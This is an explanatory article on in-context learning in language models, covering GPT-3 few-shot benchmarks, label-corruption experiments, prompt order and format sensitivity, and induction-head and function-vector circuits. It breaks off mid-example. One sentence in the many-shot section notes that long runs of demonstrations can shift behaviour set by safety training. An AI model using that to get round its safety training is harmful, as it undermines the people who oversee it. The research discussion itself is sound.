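# In-context learning in language models

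## What in-context learning is and how GPT-3 made it known

In-context learning is the ability of a trained language model to do a new task from a description or a few solved examples in its prompt, with no change to the model itself. The prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. Here is a short one:

```
A waste of two hours. -> negative
Funny from start to finish. -> positive
I walked out halfway through. -> negative
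The best thing she has directed. ->
```

A large language model will almost certainly continue this with "positive", even though the prompt contains no instruction and the model needs no training specific to the task. If French translations replace the labels, the same model will translate the last line instead. The model keeps nothing from the prompt afterwards, so a new prompt without the three solved lines gets the same answer it would have got before. Researchers call each solved line a demonstration and the unanswered line at the end the test input.

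### How a model completes a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write text, it picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

What turns the input into those probabilities is a very large set of numbers, the model's weights (or parameters). Developers set them in pretraining. The model predicts each token of a huge body of text from the tokens before it, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly, in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. The quantity that the procedure pushes down is the loss:

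loss at token *t* = −log p(token *t* | tokens 1 to *t* − 1)

The loss is zero if the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Fine-tuning is further training of the same general kind on examples of a particular task, and it also changes the weights.

A forward pass is one run of the model's calculation, from input tokens to output probabilities. A model answers a prompt using only forward passes, without the weight updates that follow them in training. The demonstrations can therefore affect the answer only through activations, the temporary numbers that the model computes from the prompt.

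Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design in which attention heads carry information from one token to another. A transformer is a stack of layers with several heads in each (GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads). At every token, a head computes three lists of numbers from the current activations. The query encodes what the head is looking for, the key encodes what the token offers to a search, and the value holds the information that the head will pass on if the search succeeds. At token *i* the head compares its query *qᵢ* with the key *kⱼ* of each token *j* up to that point, and converts the matches into shares that add up to one:

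share(*i*, *j*) = exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*qᵢ* · *kₘ* / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key lists. The head's output at token *i* is the sum of the values *vⱼ*, each multiplied by its share. Fixed weights determine how the head computes queries, keys and values, but the inputs come from the prompt, so the same head can move quite different information in different prompts. One kind of head, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it.

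### The precursor, GPT-2

The idea of putting examples in the prompt is older than GPT-3. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that a system that can do many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task), and that ordinary language can express the task as well as the input. The web also contains many accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as an article that quotes a French phrase and then gives the English. A model that predicts such passages well must, in effect, have learned to identify the task and do it.

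Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on translation by filling its prompt with pairs of the form "english sentence = french sentence" and ending with an English sentence and an equals sign. The results were poor, though the training text had been filtered to remove non-English pages and they found only about 10 megabytes of French left in it. From English to French, the model scored 5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. This was slightly worse than word-by-word substitution using a bilingual word list. From French to English, it scored 11.5, while the best system at the time trained without paired translations scored 33.5. They also put example questions and answers in the prompt for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and GPT-2 answered 4.1% correctly. They called these tests "zero-shot" because no weights had changed, although some of the prompts contained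 demonstrations. The term now refers only to prompts without demonstrations.

### The GPT-3 experiments

The standard method at the time was to pretrain a model and then fine-tune it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, objected that such datasets are hard to collect for every task, that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can learn accidental regularities in it, and that people don't need so many examples to learn a task. They expected in-context learning to improve with model size, as the loss was known to do. To test this, they trained eight models of nearly the same design on 300 billion tokens each, ranging in size from 125 million weights to the 175 billion of GPT-3.

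They did no fine-tuning. Each model took each test under up to three conditions:

- Zero-shot: an instruction in plain language and no demonstrations.
- One-shot: one demonstration, usually with the instruction.
- Few-shot: as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100, since the models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

For most tasks, the GPT-3 researchers drew the demonstrations at random from the task's training set. On multiple-choice questions, they took the option the model gave the highest probability, usually after adjusting for length, rather than having it write an answer. Later models accept far longer prompts, and prompting with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations is called many-shot.

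The table shows some of GPT-3's scores. They are percentages of correct answers, except for CoQA and QuAC, which use F1, a score out of 100 that measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer.

| Benchmark | Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned system, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions | Factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
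| CoQA (F1) | Conversation about a passage | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| QuAC (F1) | Student questions a teacher about a passage | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE-h | High-school English exams | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | Does one sentence follow from another? | 34.5 | 35.1 | 40.2 | 48.3 |

GPT-3's most prominent result was on TriviaQA, where it overtook a fine-tuned system that could look up documents. The best fine-tuned system that, like GPT-3, answered from its weights alone had scored 60.5%. On CoQA, GPT-2 had scored 55 the year before, also without fine-tuning. But GPT-3 achieved most of its score on both benchmarks without demonstrations, which added 6.9 points on TriviaQA and 3.5 on CoQA. WebQuestions shows the effect of in-context learning more clearly, because demonstrations nearly tripled the score. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions, or the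 style of the expected answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text, and that the demonstrations compensated for the difference.

Demonstrations can show a model what form an answer should take. The LAMBADA test asks a model to supply the last word of a passage. A language model cannot know that the word must be the last, so it also assigns probability to words that would continue the sentence. When Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and showed GPT-3 several solved ones, its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. Extra context does not always help, however. With only one solved exercise, GPT-3 scored 72.5%, lower than with none, and the smallest model dropped from 42.7% without demonstrations to 22.0% with them.

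GPT-3 also failed clearly on some tasks. On RACE-h, demonstrations raised its score by 1.3 points but left it more than 40 points behind the best fine-tuned system, and it did little better on QuAC. ANLI has three possible answers, so guessing yields about 33%, and every model except the largest scored near that even with demonstrations. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% few-shot, where guessing would yield 50%. Several of the tasks it did poorly on require comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues guessed that a model that reads only from left to right has trouble looking back to compare, but they did not train another kind of model to check.

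Another concern was that GPT-3's training text might have contained the test questions. The team had tried to remove them, but a bug left some in. Retraining would have cost too much, so they rescored the model on only the questions with no detectable overlap. Most benchmark scores hardly changed.

### What changed with size

Across all eight models, zero-shot accuracy averaged over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster, so the gap between them widened. This finding gave the paper its title. Brown and colleagues took it as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning. They offered the averaged curve as a heuristic and warned against treating it as a rigorous benchmark. The warning is fair because the curve combines tasks with different floors, ceilings and numbers of demonstrations.

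The results on individual benchmarks are stronger evidence that larger models gain more from examples in the prompt. On WebQuestions, the smallest model rose from 1.8% zero-shot to 5.5% few-shot, a gain of under 4 points, while the largest gained 27. On SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, the smallest model rose from 40.6 to 50.2 and the largest from 58.2 to 73.2. Part of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores on SuperGLUE is an artefact. The models scored 0% zero-shot on WiC, one of the eight tasks. That is far below chance, which suggests that the prompt format did not work, so the score is little evidence of what the models knew. But this adds six or seven points to the gap for both the smallest and the largest model, so it cannot explain why the gap grew from 9.6 points to 15.

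Whether a model needs demonstrations depends on the model and the task. Developers now routinely fine-tune models to follow instructions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) observe in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that a description of the task sometimes works nearly as well as demonstrations, though using both often works better.

### Two ways of measuring it

Few-shot accuracy, the measure in the GPT-3 experiments, is the share of test inputs that a model gets right after some number of demonstrations. It is the more common meaning of "in-context learning" in the literature. Its drawback is that the result depends on the experimenter's choice of tasks, wording and number of demonstrations.

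The other measure needs no tasks. In ordinary text, later tokens are easier to predict than early ones, because the preceding pages have settled the language, the subject, the names and the style. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, recorded the loss at each position and found that it falls with position along a regular curve, a power law. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reduced the curve to one number by comparing the 500th token of a text with the 50th. They admitted that the two positions were somewhat arbitrary, and reported that other choices led to the same conclusions. With the sign arranged so that a higher number means more learning, the measure is

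token-loss difference = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

with the averages taken over many texts. The name comes from Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, who proposed it because Olsson's group had called the quantity simply the "in-context learning score".

The token-loss difference includes every way that context improves prediction. If a novel introduces a character with an unusual surname, a model that copies the surname when it reappears at token 500 will lower its loss there, but no one would say it had learned a task. Lampinen and colleagues count any context that usefully lowers later loss as producing a kind of in-context learning, from working out whom a pronoun refers to up to following instructions. They treat the labelled-examples format as a narrow special case. This usage is reasonable, but much broader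 than the GPT-3 paper's.

A component can appear responsible for in-context learning on one measure but not on another. Olsson and colleagues described their measure, the token-loss difference, as a broad view that correlates on average with performance on particular tasks, so for some years researchers could hope that the choice of measure mattered little. Yin and Steinhardt tested this in 12 models of up to 7 billion weights by disabling selected attention heads and measuring both the token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy. Disabling the heads that mattered most for few-shot accuracy had little effect on the token-loss difference. Induction heads generally showed the reverse pattern, with a larger effect on the token-loss difference than on few-shot accuracy. Several disagreements about the circuits result from using different measures.

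### Learning a task or recognising it

It is unclear from either number whether the demonstrations teach the model a new skill or only show it which of the skills it learned in pretraining to use. Brown and colleagues worded their definitions to cover both possibilities and listed the uncertainty among the limitations of their work. They thought the answer lay on a spectrum between the two and could vary by task. Translation must be learned in pretraining, since 64 sentence pairs are too few to learn French from. Made-up tasks seemed the most likely to be learned from the demonstrations.

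Brown and colleagues built some tasks to test whether GPT-3 learns from the prompt. In one, it had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded 8% of the time zero-shot, 45% after one demonstration and 67% after a hundred. Since the model could barely do the task without demonstrations, and such strings are unlikely to occur in web text, they concluded that it appears to learn the task from the prompt, though they could not be certain what the training data contained. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a model that had already learned to ignore stray punctuation might still need examples to find out that the user wanted this, and its scores would rise in the same way. Demonstrations also raised GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition from 77% to 100%, though it evidently did not learn to add from them, which shows how hard it is to distinguish learning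 a task from recognizing one already learned.

Olsson and colleagues later distinguished between learning a new ability and "locating" an old one, and called the stronger claim controversial. Rising scores are consistent with either account. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the demonstrations, for instance by giving them wrong answers, and see whether the model's answers follow them.

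## What a model takes from the demonstrations in its prompt

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested language models on prompts that kept the demonstrations' inputs but replaced each label with one drawn at random from the task's possible answers. Accuracy hardly fell. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, learns from the pairing of inputs with labels, so one trained on reviews with random labels will do no better than guessing.

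### The random-label experiment

The team tested six models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 demonstrations in the prompt. They got answers from each model in two ways. The direct method, which is the usual one, chooses the label with the highest probability given the demonstrations and the test input. The channel method puts the label before the input throughout the prompt and chooses the label that makes the test input most probable.

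direct: the *c* that maximises p(*c* | demonstrations, *x*)

channel: the *c* that maximises p(*x* | reversed demonstrations, *c*)

Replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly every model and method. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even demonstrations with every label wrong were clearly better than none, though they lowered the classification score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by nearly 10 points compared with correct labels.

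Other changes to the demonstrations reduced accuracy more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection of text, accuracy fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When they used random English words as labels, the direct method lost 5 to 16 points. The channel method lost at most 2, probably because a channel model takes labels as input and doesn't have to generate them. Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels were no better overall than no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly provide information about the kind of text in the inputs, the possible answers and the format. The knowledge of which reviews are positive comes from pretraining. They wrote that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt if "learning" means picking up the link between inputs and labels.

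### Why later experiments disagreed

The averages hid large differences between tasks. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, reran the experiment on 17 classification datasets with the direct method and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of demonstrations with the correct label)

Averaged over the datasets, the slope β₁ was as high as 0.309, so a prompt with every label wrong would score about 31 points below one with every label right. On a task with two labels, random labels are right half the time, so the same slope implies a loss of about 15 points, several times the average loss in the original experiment. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels.

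Slopes near zero mostly came from tasks that the models could hardly do even with correct labels. Corrupting the labels barely lowers the accuracy of a model that is already guessing, so including such tasks makes labels look less important than they are. In the hate speech dataset, one label is much more common than the other, so corrupting the labels also changes how often each appears, which explains part of the effect there. Yoo and colleagues therefore balanced the labels in several such datasets. Sensitivity fell, but the slopes were still 0.19 for one model and 0.31 for another.

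Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, 2023) tested models of up to 70 billion weights with every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt. They recorded the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy, since a model can become much less sure of an answer without changing it. When a model could do a task at all, random labels in the demonstrations almost always lowered that probability. The largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, did worse on all nine tasks when the labels were random.

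They gave four reasons why the 2022 result looked so different. The 2022 study measured only accuracy. It used 16 demonstrations, and random labels do more harm as the prompt gets longer. Only one of its models had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models are more sensitive to random labels. Some of its tasks may also have been too hard for the models. The channel method probably contributed too, since Yoo and colleagues found it less sensitive to labels than the direct method. The original results therefore hold for smaller models with short prompts, but the general conclusion that models ignore the pairing does not hold.

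### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named the two sides of this debate task recognition and task learning. If a model only recognises a familiar task, shuffling the labels among the inputs makes no difference. If it learns a new mapping from inputs to labels, the pairs matter. Experimenters separate the two by changing the labels:

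| Labels in the prompt | "A waste of two hours." | "Funny from start to finish." | What a correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | negative | positive | Recognition or learning |
| Random | either, by chance | either, by chance | Recognition |
| Abstract | foo | bar | Learning which label goes with which kind of review |
| Flipped | positive | negative | Following the pairs against the meaning of the labels |

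Pan and colleagues used the first three on 16 classification datasets and three model families, with models ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights. For the abstract labels, they used digits, letters or symbols and removed every hint of the task from the wording. They also reassigned the labels for each prompt so that no accidental association could help.

With random labels, accuracy was roughly the same at every model size and every number of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance. With abstract labels, small models did poorly regardless of the number of demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. In the largest models, with 32 demonstrations, abstract labels gave much higher accuracy than random ones. GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model needed only 16 demonstrations to do as well with abstract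 labels as with true ones. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

It is less clear how much a model learns in the abstract condition. A model that already distinguishes praise from complaint only has to learn that "bar" is the label for praise. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that this might count as an advanced form of recognition. In *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024), Mao, Liu and colleagues set a stricter standard, reserving "skill learning" for cases in which the model acquires a way of generating data that it did not encounter in pretraining.

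The best evidence that models can learn something new from demonstrations comes from Kossen and colleagues, who built a task from private messages between two of the paper's authors. The model had to identify which of them wrote a given message. The messages had never been public, so although a model may well have learned in pretraining how to tell writers apart in general, it could only have learned these two writers' styles from the prompt. All but one of the models tested beat chance, and larger LLaMA-2 models did better.

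Most prompts use true labels and allow both processes at once. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

### Labels that contradict their meaning

Flipping the labels in a prompt tests whether a model follows the demonstrations or relies on what it learned in pretraining. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class and scored the answers against the true labels. A score far below 50% means the model followed the flipped labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every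 answer. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, fell to 31%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the largest GPT-3 model fell only to the level of guessing.

"Larger language models do in-context learning differently" reports an experiment in which the labels in the demonstrations were replaced with "foo" and "bar". This reduced accuracy far more in small models than in large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion.

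Fine-tuning PaLM to follow instructions improved its performance with unrelated labels, by 9.6 points for the smallest version, but the fine-tuned models could no longer follow flipped labels. This makes sense because the labels in instruction data nearly always have their usual meanings. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) introduced symbol tuning, which further fine-tunes models on demonstrations with arbitrary labels. This raised accuracy on flipped labels by 26 to 34 points, though on average only to about chance.

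Wei and colleagues called overriding a word's meaning an emergent ability, one that appears only in large models. Kossen and colleagues disputed this. All their models, including some with only 7 billion weights, learned flipped labels to better than chance. Even the largest stayed less certain of flipped answers than of ordinary ones, and this gap had stopped narrowing by the time the prompt was full. Later evidence has weakened the case for a size threshold, but larger models do follow the demonstrations more closely. Gao and Gao (2026) report the same trend between 0.6 and 8 billion weights in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*.

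### Order and format

A prompt's score also depends on choices that carry no information about the task, such as the order of the demonstrations. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four labelled film-review snippets. Depending on the order, the same model could score over 85% or close to 50%, the score expected from guessing. How well an order worked with one model did not predict how well it worked with another. One order gave 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down, and the rankings of the 24 orders for two sizes of GPT-3 were almost uncorrelated (0.05). In most of the failures, the model gave nearly every input the same label.

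Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) explained much of this in *Calibrate Before Use*. Reordering four demonstrations moved a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights from 54.3% to 93.4% on the same kind of task, and they identified three biases behind such swings:

- Majority label bias: the model favours labels that are frequent in the prompt. With a single demonstration it often just repeats that label, which is why one demonstration can be worse than none.
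- Recency bias: it favours labels near the end. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of test inputs negative.
- Common token bias: it favours words that were frequent in pretraining. Sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common classes, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Together these biases mostly shift all of the model's probabilities in one direction, so Zhao and colleagues measured the shift and divided it out. They ended the prompt with a meaningless test input, such as "N/A", and recorded the probability of each label. An unbiased model would give each of two labels 50%, but after one negative and one positive demonstration, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

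Suppose that a real review then gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". The corrected scores are

Positive: 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94

Negative: 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10

and the answer changes to "Negative". With two labels, the correction amounts to raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. It needs no labelled data, and it raised accuracy by up to 30 points. But it is not a complete cure, since Lu and colleagues found that scores still varied widely between orders after calibration.

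Recency also affects which labelling rule a model follows. Kossen and colleagues built prompts in which half of the demonstrations had true labels and half had flipped ones. The models' answers leaned towards whichever kind came last. A learning algorithm that weighed all its data equally would not have been affected by the order.

Order matters less in newer models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 14 open models of up to 27 billion weights and OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano, with 8 to 28 demonstrations per prompt. Reordering a fixed set of demonstrations gave an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, and choosing different demonstrations gave 2.3. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than choice. A typical variation of two points is small compared with the collapses of 2021, though an average can hide a few very bad orders. By testing 64 to 128 orders on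 a set of labelled examples, they found one close to the best available, but a good order for one mathematics dataset was no better than average on another.

Formatting can cause very large swings in accuracy. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between demonstrations, trying 30 characters on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The gap between the best and worst was 18 points for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, 24 for a Qwen model and 29 for a Gemma model, all fine-tuned to follow instructions. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". A Llama model nearly nine times larger than the first was no less sensitive to the choice of character.

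Gaps between the best and worst of 30 options exaggerate the effect a user is likely to see. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all the characters, so most of them did little harm. Some of the drop in scores may also reflect problems with scoring rather than lost ability. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), a study of four instruction-tuned models and 140,000 answers, attributes much of the difference between formats to answers that the scoring program could not read. Its prompts contained single questions, so the finding may not fully apply to lists of demonstrations.

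More capable models are generally less sensitive to prompt format, but they are still affected by it. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, Sclar and colleagues found differences of up to 76 points between formats for a Llama 2 model in few-shot tests. The literature review in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5, but still sensitive. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) adds that instruction-tuned models still do worse on valid instructions with wording that was not in their training. A score from a single prompt format is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. Su and colleagues could make any of their models rank first by choosing the separator.

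### How many demonstrations to use

Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight demonstrations, whether the labels were true or random. This fits task recognition, since a few examples are enough to identify a familiar task. Task learning benefits from more examples, as the abstract-label results showed. Kossen and colleagues also found that accuracy levelled off early while the probability of the correct label kept rising, so measuring accuracy alone can miss continued improvement.

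Earlier models accepted too few tokens to test very large numbers of demonstrations. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts around a million tokens, and reported substantial gains from hundreds or thousands of demonstrations on a wide range of tasks. Results were comparable to those from fine-tuning. On a test of sentiment in financial news, the model became nearly as accurate with flipped labels as with true ones when given enough demonstrations. This is evidence against the view that no prompt can overcome a preference learned in pretraining, although Kossen's group had based that view mainly on the models' confidence. Long lists of questions without answers also helped on some reasoning problems, which suggests that the model still relies partly on recognizing the task, even in very long prompts.

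Long prompts also seem to make the order of demonstrations matter less. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Bertsch and colleagues that models given hundreds of demonstrations become much less sensitive to order. Lu and colleagues had found no such reduction in GPT-2, but its prompts could hold only 1,024 tokens. A long series of demonstrations can also shift behaviour that developers instilled through safety training.

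### Demonstrations compared with fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues' results are as uneven as those of the original GPT-3 experiments. With four demonstrations, GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film reviews, close to the 95.0% of a model fine-tuned on the full training set. On sorting questions by type, it averaged only 72.1%, compared with 97.4% for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model had far more data, so these comparisons cannot show which method makes better use of the same information.

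*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares learning from a prompt with fine-tuning on the same text. The team invented the facts in the text so that no model could have met them in pretraining, then tested models on conclusions the text only implied, such as the reverse of a stated relation or the last step of a syllogism. Models generalised more flexibly from the prompt on several kinds of inference, though fine-tuned models could handle reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Fine-tuning improved when the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn from the text in context. Because the prompts held facts rather than solved examples, the result is stronger evidence about how models read information in context than about how they learn a labelling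 task. Fine-tuning has a practical advantage for recurring tasks, since a prompted model must process the demonstrations again with every new prompt unless the developer stores the intermediate results.

### Whether newer models still need demonstrations

Instructions and demonstrations can both convey what the task is, so an instruction helps more when the demonstrations' labels reveal less about it. In Wei, Hou and colleagues' baseline scores for the largest instruction-tuned PaLM, with four demonstrations per class, adding an instruction raised average accuracy from 77.4% to 82.2% when the labels were meaningful and from 58.1% to 70.7% when they were arbitrary.

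Demonstrations can hurt the performance of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that demonstrations consistently worsened the results of its R1 model, and advised users to describe the problem and the desired format instead. That advice suits mathematics problems, where the model doesn't need examples to determine what counts as an answer. It may not suit tasks such as identifying which of two private correspondents wrote a message, where the examples contain information that the user could not easily put into an instruction.

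## The attention circuits involved and the training that forms them

A transformer produces its answer at the last token and relies on attention heads to bring information there from the demonstrations, so researchers studying the mechanism behind in-context learning have mostly looked for the heads responsible.

### Induction heads

Suppose that a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the current token is a second "Mrs". Call "Mrs" A and "Dursley" B, treating each as one token, so that the sequence is A B … A. An induction head completes it with B, with the help of another head in an earlier layer:

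1. At B, a previous-token head attends to the token just before and copies its identity into B's activations, which now carry the information that A came before.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query that matches the keys of tokens that follow an A. B's key matches, so B gets most of the head's attention.
3. The head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises the probability that B comes next.

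*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit needs two layers because B and the second A share no information until the previous-token head has marked B as following A. The rule works for any A and B, so researchers can find induction heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much attention a head pays to the token that followed the same token in the first copy.

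Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they measured by the token-loss difference. They studied 34 transformers during training. In models with at least two layers, the difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A gain of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by about 1.5.) Induction heads formed during the same period. They never formed in one-layer models, where the token-loss difference stayed small.

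The change also made some predictions worse. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". An induction head would cause this error because "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared twice.

Two things can happen at the same time without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

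new key at *j* = *s* × *kⱼ* + (1 − *s*) × *kⱼ₋₁*

Training sets *s*, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. The mixing replaces the previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The strongest evidence came from ablation in small attention-only models, where disabling the induction heads removed almost all of the token-loss difference.

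The team had no ablations for its largest models and rated its evidence for them as correlational. However, it found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-token test and also did more abstract matching. One matched words across English, French and German. In text where each line followed one of four templates, another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same template. Such heads seem to match tokens that are similar to the current one, not just identical to it. This makes it plausible that induction contributes to tasks like classification, though a few examples cannot show how much.

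### Function vectors

Todd et al. and Hendel et al. found another candidate, the function vector, at about the same time. It is an internal activation that encodes the demonstrated task. To extract one for "give the opposite", an experimenter runs many prompts with antonym pairs, averages each attention head's output at the last token, and adds up the averages of the heads that matter most for the task. If the experimenter then adds this sum to the model's activations on a prompt with no antonym pairs, the model still produces antonyms.

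To find which heads matter, Yin and Steinhardt followed Todd's group in shuffling the demonstrations' labels, so that the prompt no longer shows the task, and then restoring one head at a time to its average output for that task:

function-vector score = output for the correct answer with the head restored − output without it

In most of the 12 models tested, adding the function vector to shuffled prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

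Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of attention heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models, no head was on both lists, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. Function-vector heads still tended to have high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile, so disabling many induction heads also disables some function-vector heads. To separate the two effects, they repeated the ablations while leaving the top heads of the other kind intact.

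With this control, disabling function-vector heads still greatly reduced few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks. In models above 1 billion weights, disabling induction heads reduced it about as much as disabling random heads. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, disabling induction heads and disabling function-vector heads had about the same effect on accuracy. In models above 345 million weights, disabling induction heads had a larger effect on the token-loss difference than disabling function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed with size. So the 2022 result holds for the token-loss difference, but not for few-shot accuracy in larger models.

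Induction heads may still be necessary for function vectors to develop. In training checkpoints of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models develop the more effective function-vector mechanism. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and the researchers did not test the idea by removing induction heads during training.

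In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) inserted short copied strings of random tokens into the training text of models with up to 1 billion weights. This increased induction-head activity but did not consistently improve few-shot accuracy. Disabling the strongest induction heads still hurt these models more than disabling random ones, and the relative loss was largest in models trained only on natural text.

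Which heads matter also depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance at predicting artificial token sequences. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) found that function vectors explain performance well when the answer is a stored fact, such as a country's capital, but much less well when the task requires reading a passage, such as judging its sentiment. Most of the tasks in Todd's collection have stored facts as answers.

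Training can also change how much a model relies on different attention heads. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) studied models that reuse layers, either by duplicating them during training or by running the same block several times. The 3-billion-weight models depended more on induction heads for few-shot accuracy than an ordinary transformer did, although function-vector heads remained important.

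Other heads apply induction to roles instead of tokens. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two random-token sequences of the form ABA or ABB and an unfinished third, which the model completed correctly 95% of the time. Early heads marked each token's role in the pattern, middle heads predicted the next role, and late heads retrieved the token in that role. The middle heads were distinct from ordinary induction heads.

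### One prompt through a circuit

Ablation shows that a head matters, but leaves open what it passes on and to which other heads. Gao and Gao traced the steps for sentence classification with arbitrary labels, mainly in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. Consider this prompt, to which the right answer is "foo":

```
A waste of two hours. -> foo
Funny from start to finish. -> bar
I walked out halfway through. -> foo
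The best thing she has directed. -> bar
I want my money back. ->
```

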